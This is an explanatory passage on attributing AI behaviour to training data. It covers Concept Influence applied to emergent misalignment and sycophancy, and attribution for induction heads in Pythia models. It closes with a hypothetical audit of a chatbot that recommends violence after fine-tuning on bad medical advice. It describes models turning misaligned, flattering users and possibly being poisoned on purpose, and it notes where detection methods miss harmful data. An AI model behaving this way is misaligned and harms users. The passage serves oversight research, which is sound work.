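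Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, apply the idea to emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model that developers fine-tune on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. An ordinary influence function starts from one of the resulting bad answers and tends to return examples that share its words or subject. Kowal and colleagues start instead from a direction v in the model's activity that represents a trait, such as an "evil" persona. Let f_v(q, θ) = v · a(q, θ) be how active this direction is on the query q. In the notation used earlier for influence functions, removing training example z changes it by about

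f_v(q, θ₋z) − f_v(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f_v(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Only the query gradient differs from the ordinary formula. A negative result means the direction would be less active without z, so z strengthened the trait.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on four datasets containing bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless.
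2. They ranked the examples in each dataset by their influence on the evil direction.
3. They trained the model again without the highest-ranked examples, or on those examples alone.
4. Another language model rated the new model's answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

In every case, removing the top examples substantially lowered the rating, and training on them alone raised it. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave a rating of about 1, while training on its most influential part gave one about ten times as high. The harmless half had apparently masked much of the effect. Results were similar for a Llama model and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users.

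These results are more encouraging than those of most deletion experiments. They also agree with Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice. In that test, choosing examples by the model's internal activity worked better than EK-FAC, but having a language model read each example worked best.

### Faster approximations and what they lose

Concept Influence takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive two simpler versions. They drop the curvature H, then ignore how changes to the parameters link the training example with the query. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's activity. The first version approximates this gradient by the difference between the activity on the training answer y and on y′, the model's own answer to the same prompt x. The second version is even simpler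 and uses only the activity on y.

| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | full formula, for one answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | full formula, for direction v | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) | 57 |

The first two times exclude preparing the curvature, so the real gap is larger. For a fine-tuning dataset of 25,000 examples, the vector filter would take about 24 minutes and Concept Influence about eight hours.

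The vector filter has become a similarity search, because it measures only how closely an example's activity matches a direction. Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 for evil and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 2.9. Another training answer scores 2.0, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model has little left to learn from it. The projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which gives 0.1 and 2.0, so it ranks the second higher.

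Both shortcuts did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data were close in subject to the behavior, as with medical advice and opinions, but they were much less reliable when the subjects were further apart. On the faulty mathematics, the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples, presumably because wrong sums don't look like evil behavior. This is a serious weakness, since an overseer most needs help when the harmful examples don't resemble the harm they cause.

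On a real collection of chat conversations, though, the vector filter gave the best result. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The ratings are all low on a 100-point scale, so the safety benefit was small, but the developer could discard 95% of the data without lowering the instruction-following score.

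Kowal and colleagues also used sparse autoencoder features to summarize the influential data. When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned Qwen model recommended a weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food highest. Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest, and these came almost entirely from the harmful half of the data. Its top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the ordinary method's, but that ratio means little because ordinary influence functions measure effects on a loss and Concept Influence measures effects on internal activity. The features came from an autoencoder for Gemma, so they describe the topics of the data and not how Qwen processed it.

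### Tracing a component to the data that built it

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a component that researchers already understand. Induction heads help a language model continue patterns. If a text has mentioned "Anna Kovacs" and "Anna" occurs again, an induction head makes "Kovacs" more likely. Let θ_c be the parameters of one such head and g a measure of how well it does this. The influence of a training example z on the head is then

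−∇g(θ_c)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_c),

where H_c is the curvature for those parameters alone. A positive score means that z strengthens the head.

Chen and colleagues reran part of the training of four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads develop faster. Doing the same with random examples had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the heads. This supports the long-standing view that the heads contribute to that ability, though something else could have caused both to change.

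The influential examples included XML and LaTeX code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". A head that continues patterns can learn a lot from such repetition, but an overseer who didn't know what the head does would probably dismiss the list as a malfunction. Mechanistic knowledge can therefore explain influential examples that look irrelevant. To confirm the explanation, Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate similar repetitive text. Adding this text made the heads about 10% to 16% stronger by the end of the test period.

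No particular document was necessary, however. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, and they continued to develop even when the researchers left 95% of the examples out of training for a test period. The influential examples mainly determined how fast the heads developed. The score also misses data that affected a head indirectly, by changing other components that feed into it. For models with one and seven billion parameters, the researchers looked at the top examples but did not retrain the models. The largest obstacle for an overseer is that somebody must first find the component. Researchers have studied induction heads for years, but nobody has a similar account of the components behind, say, a preference for younger job applicants.

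### A model trained on bad medical advice

Suppose a company fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B on medical answers without noticing that half of them are wrong. A user asks the resulting chatbot how to deal with a former friend, and it recommends violence. The company gives an auditor the fine-tuning data and the model's parameters from before and after.

An influence function returns a ranked list of training answers. One near the top might advise a patient with chest pain to wait a week before calling a doctor. The auditor can see that this is dangerous, find out who supplied it and look for more answers from the same source. She can delete them and retrain the chatbot to check whether it still recommends violence. But the list doesn't show what chest pain has to do with a former friend, and it may include harmless answers that merely mention friendship.

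If she compares the model's activity before and after fine-tuning, as Shone and Dunlap do for each neuron, she might find that a direction for malicious characters has become much more active. She could then suppress it and see whether the recommendation disappears. The company could also monitor this direction in other conversations and block suspicious answers that same day, without retraining. But she wouldn't know which data strengthened it, so the company could make the same mistake with its next model.

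Concept Influence connects the two findings. She uses the malicious direction as the query and gets back the medical answers that strengthened it, including the one about chest pain. She learns from this what the medical answers and the violent recommendation have in common inside the model. She could start with the vector filter, because the shortcuts worked well on the medical advice dataset. After deleting the answers and retraining, she can check both the chatbot's behavior and the direction.

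She still can't tell why learning bad medical advice strengthened a direction for malice. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so the connection probably comes from Qwen's pretraining data, which its developer has not published. She could also miss a second problem, such as a tendency to recommend one company's drugs, because both methods started from a behavior a user had already noticed. Neither the ranked answers nor the internal direction would show whether the supplier wrote the bad advice by mistake or on purpose.
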